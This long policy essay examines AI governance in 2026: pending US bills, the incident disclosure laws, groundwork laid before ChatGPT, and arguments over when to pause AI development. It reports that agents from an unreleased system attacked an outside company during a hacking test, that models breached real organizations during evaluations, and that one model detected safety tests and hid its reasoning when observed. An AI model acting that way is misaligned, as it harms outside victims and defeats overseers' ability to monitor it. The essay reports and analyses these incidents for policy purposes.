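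In September, lawmakers announced further proposals. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the Hugging Face break-in when they presented the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the federal standards agency to write guidelines for identifying and monitoring agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban "superintelligence" permanently. The debate had by then widened beyond the break-in, because an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of several leading developers had called for slower development.

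### The accord, the China channel and the FTC

In mid-September Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush legislation. On 29 September, though, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump described it as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

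Four days earlier, the United States had announced a continuing dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Reuters reported that the two governments planned their next exchange by November. Such a channel might matter a good deal if an agent from one country attacked a target in the other, since the victim would need to know quickly whether a government was responsible. But it creates no duty to limit or test anything, and its value depends on each government learning about incidents at its own companies.

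An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, told Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, so the break-in can't have caused it.

| Step | Days after 21 July | Whom it bound | Capacity to carry it out |
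|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act introduced | 2 | Nobody, unless Congress passes them | Homeland Security and Commerce would have to build it |
| US–China incident channel announced | 66 | No developer | Depends on what each government learns from its companies |
| White House accord | 70 | Nobody legally | Mostly the companies' own auditors and boards |
| FTC confirms its investigation | 71 | Companies that receive legal demands | Existing investigators, with power to demand documents |

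Officials responded much more mildly to an unreleased, poorly controlled system than they had to Fable 5, even though the July agents had attacked another company and the June dispute concerned a way around a filter. The available legal tools help explain the difference. Export law covers foreigners' access to American technology, so it offered an obvious, if doubtful, way to stop foreigners from using Fable. It has little to do with an American company losing control of its own agents in a test. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect responses to depend on what officials happen to notice. These two cases suggest that responses also depend on which laws officials can readily use.

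### Where the bills stand in December

Neither bill had become law by the start of December. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-ranking post, which gives him a better chance of passing it in the next Congress if he fails in this one.

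Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December. The bill as he introduced it would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of changes that would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes and that she might go ahead without him. Other parts of the original package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor.

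The midterm elections, in which voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers mattered to them, have improved the bills' prospects, but their passage is still uncertain. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress supported a bill, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to make a lighter law more likely. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees support in both parties for mandatory rules on the most advanced models but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

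Congress has also begun to prepare for the next incident. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation. After an incident, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened. It has no legal powers, so it would depend on what those contacts were willing to share.

### Unreleased systems and the duty to disclose

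The July break-in complicates the claim that societies prepare for AI they can see. Lawmakers moved within two days of the disclosure, which fits the claim. But people learned about the system from an attack rather than a release. Its agents attacked an outside company, which noticed, and OpenAI then admitted that the agents were its own. If they had done similar damage inside OpenAI's network, the public might have heard nothing.

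Anthropic supplied a second example on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that the company had found three cases, going back to April, in which its models breached real organizations during faulty evaluations. So for up to about three months, lawmakers debated Mythos without knowing about these directly relevant incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed their incidents after the June crackdown, which counts against the worry that companies would hide bad news. But OpenAI spoke after its victim had gone public, and Anthropic spoke after OpenAI, so neither case shows what a company would do if it were the only one that knew.

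If the most dangerous systems stay inside companies for months, their V in the readiness model depends on how open the companies are and on disclosure law. People then learn only about last year's abilities from the early release of weaker models.

The federal process from June does little about this. A developer may offer the government a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to trusted partners. If the developer plans no release, that period never begins, even if its own agents already use the model.

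California has the clearest reporting duty now in force. SB 53 covers sufficiently large models whether or not they have been released, but it defines reportable incidents narrowly. A developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone is killed or injured. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July attack injured nobody, as far as is known, and began in a hacking test, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report it.

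SB 53 may be more useful in requiring large developers to send the state summaries, every three months by default, of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally. State officials can therefore learn something about unreleased systems, but voters and most of the people who would have to adapt cannot, because the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

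The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents does not cover models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The code of practice that OpenAI signed in 2025 calls for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, but it is disputable whether this applies to a model not yet on sale in Europe. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, starting on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. The original FRONTIER Act would replace all three states' laws with federal rules.

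Even a strict duty to report wouldn't settle who investigates. After the July break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI. Leicht welcomes this because he trusts them more than an intelligence agency that lacks the expertise. He also suggests a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence but doesn't regulate airlines. METR couldn't demand evidence, so OpenAI could have refused to let it in.

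Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act comes closest to addressing the problem. According to Lau and colleagues, it would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Developers do that work long before any release, so it's the part of their work the public is least able to see.

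## What was prepared before the systems were visible

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it relied on a 2018 law. The federal researchers who judged the model's safeguards worked at an institute founded in 2023. Governments usually respond to a surprise with whatever they already have. One way to test the claim that extra years without visible systems add little is to list the preparations that existed when OpenAI released ChatGPT, find out who made them, and see how useful they were afterwards.

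### Principles without enforcement

The largest item on that list supports the claim. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University collected the "soft law" on AI, meaning programs that set expectations governments can't directly enforce, such as principles, standards and codes of conduct. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they report 634 programs from 2001 to 2019, about 90 percent of them from 2017 or later. Only about 30 percent, roughly 190, had a publicly stated way to enforce or implement their expectations, even counting measures as mild as a committee or staff training.

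Other researchers counted far fewer than 634. *Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) mentions one catalogue of more than 150 frameworks and an analysis of 80 documents. The larger total includes many statements of intent. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI website about the study, classifies 54 percent of the 634 as recommendations or strategies and 25 percent as principles. Only 12 were voluntary bans or moratoriums. In 82 percent of cases, the organization wanted to influence others as well as itself.

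The programs dealt most often with education and job losses, transparency, and ethics. The rules governments wrote for general-purpose models after 2022 also had to cover dangerous abilities, theft of model weights and serious incidents. The nearsightedness Ord describes explains part of the mismatch. Another reason is that voluntary rules need an incentive. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant gives the example of stem cell research, where leading journals publish only scientists who follow agreed standards. Nobody had similar control over something AI developers needed.

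A few of the programs were useful. The OECD's 2019 AI principles included a definition of an AI system that Congress copied almost word for word into a law passed at the start of 2021. The EU's negotiators later used a revised version in the AI Act. Gutierrez told Tech Monitor that AI principles were a first phase before binding law. That fits this case, but one widely used definition is a small result from hundreds of documents.

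The wave of programs came years before ChatGPT, so some people did prepare for AI before it was in wide public use. But the wave followed well-publicized advances such as AlphaGo's victory in 2016, and the researchers found only 20 programs from before 2015, so people were probably responding to the AI they could already see.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The best counterexample is a US export rule issued on 7 October 2022, 54 days before ChatGPT's release. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the rule required licenses to sell China advanced AI chips and many items for supercomputers and chip factories. The bureau acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Lutnick also cited against Anthropic in 2026.

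Officials had already used export controls against individual companies. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official who now works at Anthropic, dates the start of the campaign to the first Trump administration's actions against the telecom firms ZTE and Huawei, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. The 2022 rule also covered chips made abroad. Rasser and Wolf (2022) explain in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that Washington could claim authority over these chips because all chip factories use at least some American equipment.

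The idea of controlling AI through computing power came from researchers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the policy, traces the idea to people working on AI alignment, including Bostrom and his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration’s Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* describes scholars who joined the government with a new vision for policy and quickly saw it carried out.

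It's less clear that these officials were preparing for AI nobody could see. They acted on a forecast about AI, but their reason for acting was a rival they could already see. People inside the leading labs believed that more data and computing power would make AI systems much stronger, but few outsiders did, so a speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* credits the administration with foresight. But the bureau justified the rule by citing China's weapons programs, surveillance and supercomputers, which American officials could already observe. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Rasser and Wolf add that Nvidia was about to sell a much better AI chip.

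The early start mattered because the policy needed allies. The White House had been discussing limits on chip-making equipment with the Netherlands and Japan since Biden took office in January 2021. It still had no agreement in October 2022, and both countries introduced their own controls in 2023. If the talks had begun after ChatGPT, those controls would probably have come much later. Having the 2022 rule in place also let officials amend it a year later to close loopholes, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. By April 2026 Congress was considering a bill to make companies verify where their chips are, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

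Even so, knowing about a problem early didn't ensure a solution. Rasser and Wolf pointed out in December 2022 that the controls did not stop Chinese developers from remotely using computers outside China. The law on remote access was still unclear three and a half years later, when it became one of the main weaknesses in the order against Anthropic.

The effectiveness of the controls is disputed. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who oversaw them, later called export controls "speed bumps" for China. The controls gave the US government leverage and officials who understood the chip trade, which adds to state capacity, but they did not help courts or schools deal with AI.

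### Powers that officials could borrow

Four other pieces of groundwork became useful only after ChatGPT appeared.

| Groundwork | Who built it | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation | EU legislators, in force from 2018 | Italy's order against ChatGPT |
| Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media | The internet regulator and other ministries, 2021–2022 | Rules on generative AI within nine months |
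| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Congress ordered it in January 2021, and NIST wrote it | A supplement on generative AI, and legal defenses for companies in some states |
| Defense Production Act | Congress, in 1950 | Biden's duty to report very large training runs |

Italy's authority went from inquiry to order in ten days, but the EU had needed more than six years to take the regulation from proposal to application. The authority also had experience with chatbots, having restricted Replika, an AI companion, two months earlier. Data protection authorities across the EU had the same powers, yet no other EU country blocked ChatGPT that spring, so the powers made a fast response possible but not likely. They also let the Italian authority ask about personal data and children's access, but not whether a model could help someone break into a bank.

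China's regulator had written its earlier rules for news feeds, shopping apps and deepfakes, which people were already using. The rules created a public registry of algorithms and required security assessments for some services. In 2023 the regulator applied both to chatbots that could influence public opinion, so it didn't need a new procedure.

NIST published its AI risk management framework on 26 January 2023, 57 days after ChatGPT's release, but had written almost all of it before the release. Under the framework, organizations assign responsibility for AI risks, identify and measure them, and then manage them. These steps are general enough to apply to systems the drafters had not seen. Following the framework is voluntary, but Colorado in 2024 and Texas in 2025 gave companies a legal defense if they followed it or its supplement on generative AI. State legislators needed a finished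 text when they had the chance to act, as reformers do in Kingdon's theory.

Officials can act quickly by using an existing power, but the measure then depends on a disputed reading of a law written for something else. Biden used the Defense Production Act this way. Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate in *Radical Optionality* that the reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under the act would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The companies that commented did not object to the basic idea, but some conservatives objected to using this law for the purpose, and the department abandoned the proposal after Trump revoked Biden's order.

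### How computing power became a legal threshold

Early research contributed to the idea of regulating AI models by the size of their training runs. *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. In January 2020 a larger OpenAI team, which included Amodei, showed that a language model's errors fall predictably as developers add computing power and data. If that pattern held, a regulator could use the size of a training run as a rough sign of a model's abilities before anyone had tested it.

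A proposed legal threshold came only after ChatGPT's release. In July 2023 *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by researchers from universities, policy groups and AI companies, gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of where special rules might begin. Biden's order used the same number less than four months later, and California's SB 53 adopted it in 2025. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵.

Early researchers had supplied the measure and the reasoning behind it. ChatGPT gave governments a reason to use them, and officials settled the threshold within a year. Without the earlier work, lawmakers could still have defined the most capable models by cost, number of users or test results, though they might have chosen a worse measure.

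The threshold also shows how quickly specific rules become outdated. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the comparison is a little unfair, but a cost limit clearly can miss a capable model. The Kill Switch Act of July 2026 nevertheless used a $100 million limit again. Winter and Bullock would leave such definitions to an agency, which can update them faster than a legislature can, though companies and voters would be less certain whom the law covers.

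### Preparation that can wait

Leicht and Phillips-Robins contrast repairing software with defending against a biological attack, which suggests a way to sort preparation by urgency. Work is urgent if it takes a long time and would be much the same whatever the system turned out to be. It can wait if people can do it quickly once they see a system, or if they can't do it without knowing the system first.

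| Preparation | Depends on the particular system? | Rough time needed | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching software flaws | Yes | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Blocking a particular misuse of a model | Yes | Weeks | Yes |
| Redesigning school exams | Partly | A school year or more | Mostly |
| Hiring people who can test models | A little | A year or more | No |
| Giving an agency power to demand information | A little | Years | No |
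| Pathogen surveillance | Hardly | Years | No |
| Stockpiling protective equipment | Hardly | Months to years | No |
| Deciding where advanced chips may go | Hardly | Irreversible after shipment | No |

The times are rough judgments. Biological defenses depend little on the particular AI system because masks and outbreak monitoring work regardless of who designed the pathogen. Companies that make synthetic DNA can also screen orders for dangerous sequences without knowing whether the customer used AI.

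The COVID-19 vaccines show how early research can shorten a later response. Moderna gave a volunteer the first trial dose about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American government scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew how to stabilize the protein that the vaccine needed to imitate. They had begun this work after the SARS and MERS outbreaks, so even this preparation followed a visible threat. Preparation made before a threat is visible also has to be maintained through years when nothing happens. The United States used many of its reserve masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic, did not fully replace them, and ran short in 2020.

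Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that standards for testing models with public weights cannot be created at the last minute. Similarly, if computing power becomes scarce when the armed forces need it, the decisions that matter will be chip export approvals from months or years earlier.

### Building capacity before choosing rules

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, turn this reasoning into a strategy they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later if that becomes necessary. The argument rests on four assumptions:

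- There is a real chance that AI as significant as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to handle them.
- Any technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight.
- Building competent institutions takes years, so governments can't start once the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock agree with part of the counterfactual claim, because they think governments are bad at writing detailed rules for technologies they can't yet see. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress wrote it to deal with home taping, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. But they reject the idea that the waiting years are therefore wasted.

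Under these proposals, developers would report risks to a federal agency, even if some of the information must stay secret. Whistleblowers who report a serious danger would be protected even if no one has broken a law. The government would test models, help companies protect their weights from theft, and hire more experts than it currently needs. It could also form a reserve corps of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency. Lawmakers could write rules that take effect only if a stated event occurs, such as a test showing that a model has a dangerous ability.

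The proposal is radical mainly in how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock argue that a measure is worth funding even if there is a 95 percent chance the money will be wasted, because the remaining 5 percent concerns the most important invention in history. This reasoning would justify almost any expense, so it can't help a minister choose between two measures. Money may not be the main limit anyway, because few people can test the most capable models and AI companies pay them far more than governments do.

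Critics could object that officials with new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures provide information and staff, not powers to punish. A more serious objection is that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list. They describe a dispute in which the Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries against Anthropic, over the company's position in a contract negotiation. They suggest several safeguards, including that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

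Events soon after the essay appeared in April 2026 strengthened the objection. Winter and Bullock had written that a better-informed government would need less heavy-handed measures in an emergency. In June the government had CAISI's experts, but nothing obliged the Commerce Department to consult them before it restricted Fable 5.

Leaving out emergency powers also means that a government with excellent testers might understand a dangerous model well and still be unable to stop it. Italy's authority, Biden and Lutnick all acted quickly by using emergency procedures or broad powers, two of which came from national security laws. Radical optionality is therefore more likely to improve a government's decisions than to speed them up, unless Congress also passes a narrow power to act and sets out who must approve its use.

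### Does early work count by itself?

Most of the groundwork did little until a visible system gave officials a reason to use it. In 2021, neither Italy's data protection powers nor China's registry made anyone readier for chatbots. In the readiness model, this is evidence that *a* is low and that early work multiplies *b*. The chip controls are an exception because they began to work within weeks, before the public had seen ChatGPT. Pathogen surveillance would be another, because it also detects natural outbreaks.

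The successful cases probably make early work look better than it was, because people remember the groundwork that proved useful. Gutierrez and Marchant's collection is a fairer sample of what people deliberately prepared for AI, and few of its 634 programs have an obvious link to later law. Most early efforts seem to have achieved little, though a few achieved a good deal.

A defender of the counterfactual claim can also argue that the most useful powers had little to do with AI. Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War, and EU legislators wrote their data protection regulation mainly with databases and online services in mind. Both laws would have existed even if chatbots had arrived much later. China's rules and NIST's framework did concern AI, but they responded to systems already in use. Of the cases here, only the research on computing power and, in part, the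 chip controls depended on forecasts of much stronger AI, and a fairly small group of specialists produced both.

This reply is persuasive about detailed rules and public understanding, which extra early years would probably have improved very little. It is weaker for state capacity and physical defenses. Negotiations with allies, recruitment and disease monitoring all take years and can begin without a finished AI system. They need funding, however, and before November 2022 governments mostly chose cheaper forms of preparation. An extra year without visible systems could have made societies noticeably readier if governments had spent it on inspectors, laboratories and legal powers, but the record from 2017 to 2019 suggests that they would have spent most of it on more statements of principle.

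## Whether an early or a late pause buys more readiness

If governments would have spent the extra years from an early pause in AI development on more statements of principle, the pause should perhaps come late, when people can see what they are preparing for. People have argued about this since March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major developer agreed to do so.

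Most people in this debate want developers to stop building more capable models, not to withdraw existing ones. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours points out that people would still have ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini if developers stopped tomorrow.

### The case for waiting

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, favors waiting. He wrote in an online discussion that almost nothing useful would have come from pausing shortly after GPT-4 was released. He usually thinks of pausing as spending a limited stock of poker chips, so the question is when to spend them. He would choose an international pause in two years over an immediate one, because by then AI might help with the problems the pause is meant to solve, which could "plausibly" make it ten times as useful. He also worried that an early pause with no visible benefit would make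 people less willing to pause again. He called all these views very tentative.

Some of these arguments are older than ChatGPT's success. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts listed objections she had heard to slowing AI down. One was that safety work goes best just before someone builds the risky system, so developers should get as close to it as they can and then stop. Another was that regulators can't deal well with advanced AI because it doesn't exist yet and nobody understands it. This second objection is close to the claim that societies prepare only for AI they can see.

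Davidson is probably right about a short pause in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive said in April of that year that the company was not yet training a successor to GPT-4, so a six-month halt would have changed little. But a two-year halt would have delayed AI agents while Britain was hiring its first model testers and the EU was setting up its AI Office, so both would have been further along when agents arrived.

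It's also unclear whether later systems are better to study. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was in a safety test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading it. Researchers who wait for a more capable system may get one that is harder to examine.

Davidson's factor of ten allows a rough calculation. Let an early pause be worth 1 and a late one 10, and suppose the world could have both. If *p* is the chance of a late pause when nobody has paused before, and *q* is the chance when somebody has, the early pause is worth having if

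$$1 + 10q > 10p, \quad \text{or} \quad p - q < 0.1$$

Someone who thinks late pauses are ten times better should therefore still want an early one, unless it lowers the chance of a late one by ten percentage points or more. If the world can manage only one pause, *q* is zero, and pausing early makes sense only if the late pause would otherwise have had less than a 10 percent chance of happening. This calculation leaves out the downsides of the early pause.

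### Grace's replies

Grace returned to the subject in the early summer of 2026 to answer people who want a pause, but not yet. She first argued that nobody can stop AI development the moment they decide to, and that the systems keep becoming more dangerous in the meantime.

Grace also rejected the idea that willingness to pause is a limited stock. She argued that because many people think a pause is impossible, they don't support one, so achieving a first pause would remove a major obstacle to the next. It would also leave behind the machinery for pausing. She thought it unwise to try something so important for the first time when everything depends on it.

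In her view, the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, partly because people believe that technological progress can't be stopped. She thinks they would become readier to act if they saw institutions change its course. Polls fit part of this view, since most American voters worry about AI and most doubt that the federal government can regulate it properly. But the polls don't show that a successful pause would change voters' minds.

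Grace's last reply was to people who say that today's models aren't dangerous. She wrote that some already seem somewhat dangerous and that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are. She added that by the time everyone is confident of the danger, it will be very late to start.

Her 2022 essay cites a useful precedent, the moratorium that biologists organized in the 1970s on some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). It led to lasting guidelines and a ban on certain experiments, and research resumed within a few years. But the scientists who wanted to stop were doing the work themselves, and they weren't competing for customers.

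### Disbelief, machinery and the memory of COVID-19

One reader of Grace's 2026 argument thought she had misidentified the obstacle. In the reader's view, the main problem is that few people believe AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, and visible progress is quickly changing their minds. The reader agreed that machinery for pausing would make a pause easier, but thought most of that benefit would come even if nobody paused, since governments could work out now how to track advanced chips and check that large data centers are idle. The reader expected the best time for a pause to be more than a year away, but thought good plans for verifying one were urgent.

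The evidence on whether disbelief is fading is mixed. By September 2026 the heads of several leading developers were calling for slower progress. But the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since 2023, although that share doesn't measure how soon people expect danger.

Other readers cited the US government's short-lived restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as proof that officials can stop AI quickly. The restrictions took the models away from customers within days, but Anthropic could still train new ones. An international halt to training would take much longer, because governments would have to persuade voters, agree on inspections and negotiate with rivals. One commenter expected governments to schedule the halt to start two years after they agreed to it.

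One commenter cited COVID-19 as a case in which doing something once may have made it harder to do again. Lockdowns were unpopular, and their opponents have since had years to organize. Another replied that the vaccine program was a model for next time. A third thought an early pause was about as likely to reduce the chance of a later one as to increase it. If that is right, and the two effects are of similar size, *p* and *q* are equal on average, and the calculation favors an early pause unless its own drawbacks are too great.

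Some of the disagreement comes from confusion about what limits a pause. A company or country that pauses alone can stop only for as long as it leads its rivals, so a month it uses now can't be used later. Bostrom puts current leads at a small number of months. If every country paused, the limit would be political patience, which might grow or shrink. *We're not ready*, an essay from 2023, similarly distinguishes a worldwide pause from a partial one. Its author supports an immediate worldwide pause because adequate protection could take years or even decades to build, but is less sure whether a partial pause would be good.

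### Pausing at human level

A late pause might also be harder to achieve. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, gives four reasons to expect problems with the popular proposal to wait to pause until AI can do most jobs as well as skilled people.

AI at that level would be enormously profitable, so companies would lobby hard against stopping. It would also help people build better AI, perhaps to the point where someone in a garage could do work that once needed a team of PhD researchers, and inspectors would struggle to find them. A developer deciding whether to stop would weigh certain losses against an uncertain catastrophe, which Dickens thinks would distort its judgment. Such AI might also change society so much that plans made beforehand would no longer work.

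The first reason is the easiest to quantify. Bayesian Investor's *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), an analysis by a private investor, estimates that a pause would lower the S&P 500 share index by 27.8 percent, and shares in different parts of the AI industry by 34 to 69 percent. In its scenario, an international agency drastically limits development for two years from the start of 2028, and data centers may not exceed a threshold set roughly by the best AI of 2026. One person's median guess shouldn't carry much weight, and the analysis gives no figure for an earlier pause to compare with. But a loss of that size would affect most pension savers, giving them a reason to oppose the policy.

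Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Eleven days later the company said it was postponing the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though no safety incident had forced it to. A company with public shareholders can evidently still make a short delay, but a two-year halt would test those shareholders much more.

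Dickens acknowledges that people already dislike AI and that, if it starts taking their jobs, they may demand a pause strongly enough to overcome the economic pressure. He hopes this happens but doesn't want to rely on it. He also notes that a pause "as soon as possible" may not come until AI reaches human level anyway, because building political support takes so long.

### Four ways a pause could reduce readiness

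Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several involve secret programs, military control or international conflict, and four directly concern how well society prepares.

Davidson's worry about pausing too early is the reverse of Grace's prediction. Who is right probably depends on whether people can point to something the pause achieved. Anthropic has at least named some results. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. This work protects the company's models but doesn't make a school or a court better prepared, so a voter could reasonably ask what the delay was for.

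If people call for a pause but are ignored, and no catastrophe follows, later warnings may carry less weight. This risk comes from campaigning for a pause, whether or not one happens. The 2023 letter is a fair test, because developers ignored it and no catastrophe came. Public concern still stayed high, and three and a half years later company leaders were asking for a slower pace. Bostrom also allows that a failed campaign might lead the world to prepare more seriously.

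A society that pauses has fewer chances to adapt to each new generation of AI. This would have been a strong objection to a pause before ChatGPT, but it is weaker now because institutions have barely absorbed the AI they already have. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites surveys in which 88 percent of organizations used AI for at least one business function, while the use of AI agents was below 10 percent in almost every function. Generative AI accounted for only 5.7 percent of working hours in August 2025. The article adds that factories had electricity for some time before they were redesigned around electric motors. During a pause, companies could keep learning from existing systems for years, though they would learn little about dangers that only later systems pose.

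If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, capabilities may jump when it ends, an effect called overhang. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has described a scenario in which a teenager's home computer has the power of a data center after a ten-year moratorium. The same thing happens on a small scale when companies pause. Anthropic is still doing smaller experiments, which UA.News says will make up for some of the delay.

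Overhang matters for readiness because people would meet the new abilities all at once instead of in steps. It also reduces the time gained from a pause. Christiano guessed that about half of the time lost by speeding up AI agents comes back later. If the same held in reverse, a two-year pause would gain about one year. Limiting computing power as well as training would reduce the problem, at a higher economic cost.

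### What the readiness model adds

The idea that societies prepare only for AI they can see no longer supports a late pause, though people often use it to argue for one. It favored waiting while AI was invisible. Now that AI is visible, each year adds the same amount of preparation in the basic readiness model, so a two-year pause would add as much now as it would five years from now.

A late pause produces more readiness if readiness fades because the systems change, as when a new model makes a law or a school's exam rules obsolete. Suppose readiness fades at the same rate as before, 0.1 a year, while developers release new systems, and doesn't fade during a pause. The society has four years without visible systems and eight with them, plus a two-year pause.

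| When the two-year pause comes | Readiness when the dangerous system arrives |
|---|---|
| No pause | 0.61 |
| As soon as AI becomes visible | 0.64 |
| Just before the dangerous system arrives | 0.74 |

The early pause adds little because most of what people learn during it is out of date by the end. It would match the late pause only if it also made society prepare faster afterward. With these invented numbers, the extra rate *b* would have to be about 60 percent higher in every remaining year, which is a lot to expect from a first attempt.

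The result depends on why readiness fades. The largest losses in 2025 followed a change of government in the United States, and governments can still change during a pause in AI development. If readiness fades at the same rate during a pause, the timing again makes no difference in the model. Nobody has good evidence on how much of the fading new AI systems cause. The evidence on whether a first pause helps a second is also weak, because it rests on comparisons with DNA research and pandemics.

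### Disagreements that evidence can't settle

Better evidence on those questions would still leave people divided about whose interests count. Under Bostrom's assumptions about lifespans, launching immediately increases the average lifespan of people alive today unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97 percent. Someone who also cares about the generations that would never be born would reject a launch at a much lower risk. Among people alive today, the old and the sick gain most from an early launch and are least able to wait, while healthy young people have time for a long pause.

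People also disagree about how much state control a pause is worth. At a panel on AI in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". How much monitoring people should accept is a value judgment, but how much a pause needs is a factual question, and the answer may well be less than Hodak fears while training still takes enormous data centers.

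Bostrom also fears that a temporary halt could become permanent. Grace's 2022 essay gives a milder warning about a halt that lasted decades. American regulators stopped human trials of strep A vaccines in the 1970s and did not allow them again until the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. How bad a long or permanent halt to AI would be depends on what people expect to gain from the technology.

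Both kinds of disagreement appear in the latest exchange between a developer and its critics. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because advanced AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without falling behind. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. If he is wrong about how long that will take, much of his case for stopping now fails, but he and Amodei could agree on every date and still disagree about how much risk is worth taking to get the benefits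 sooner.
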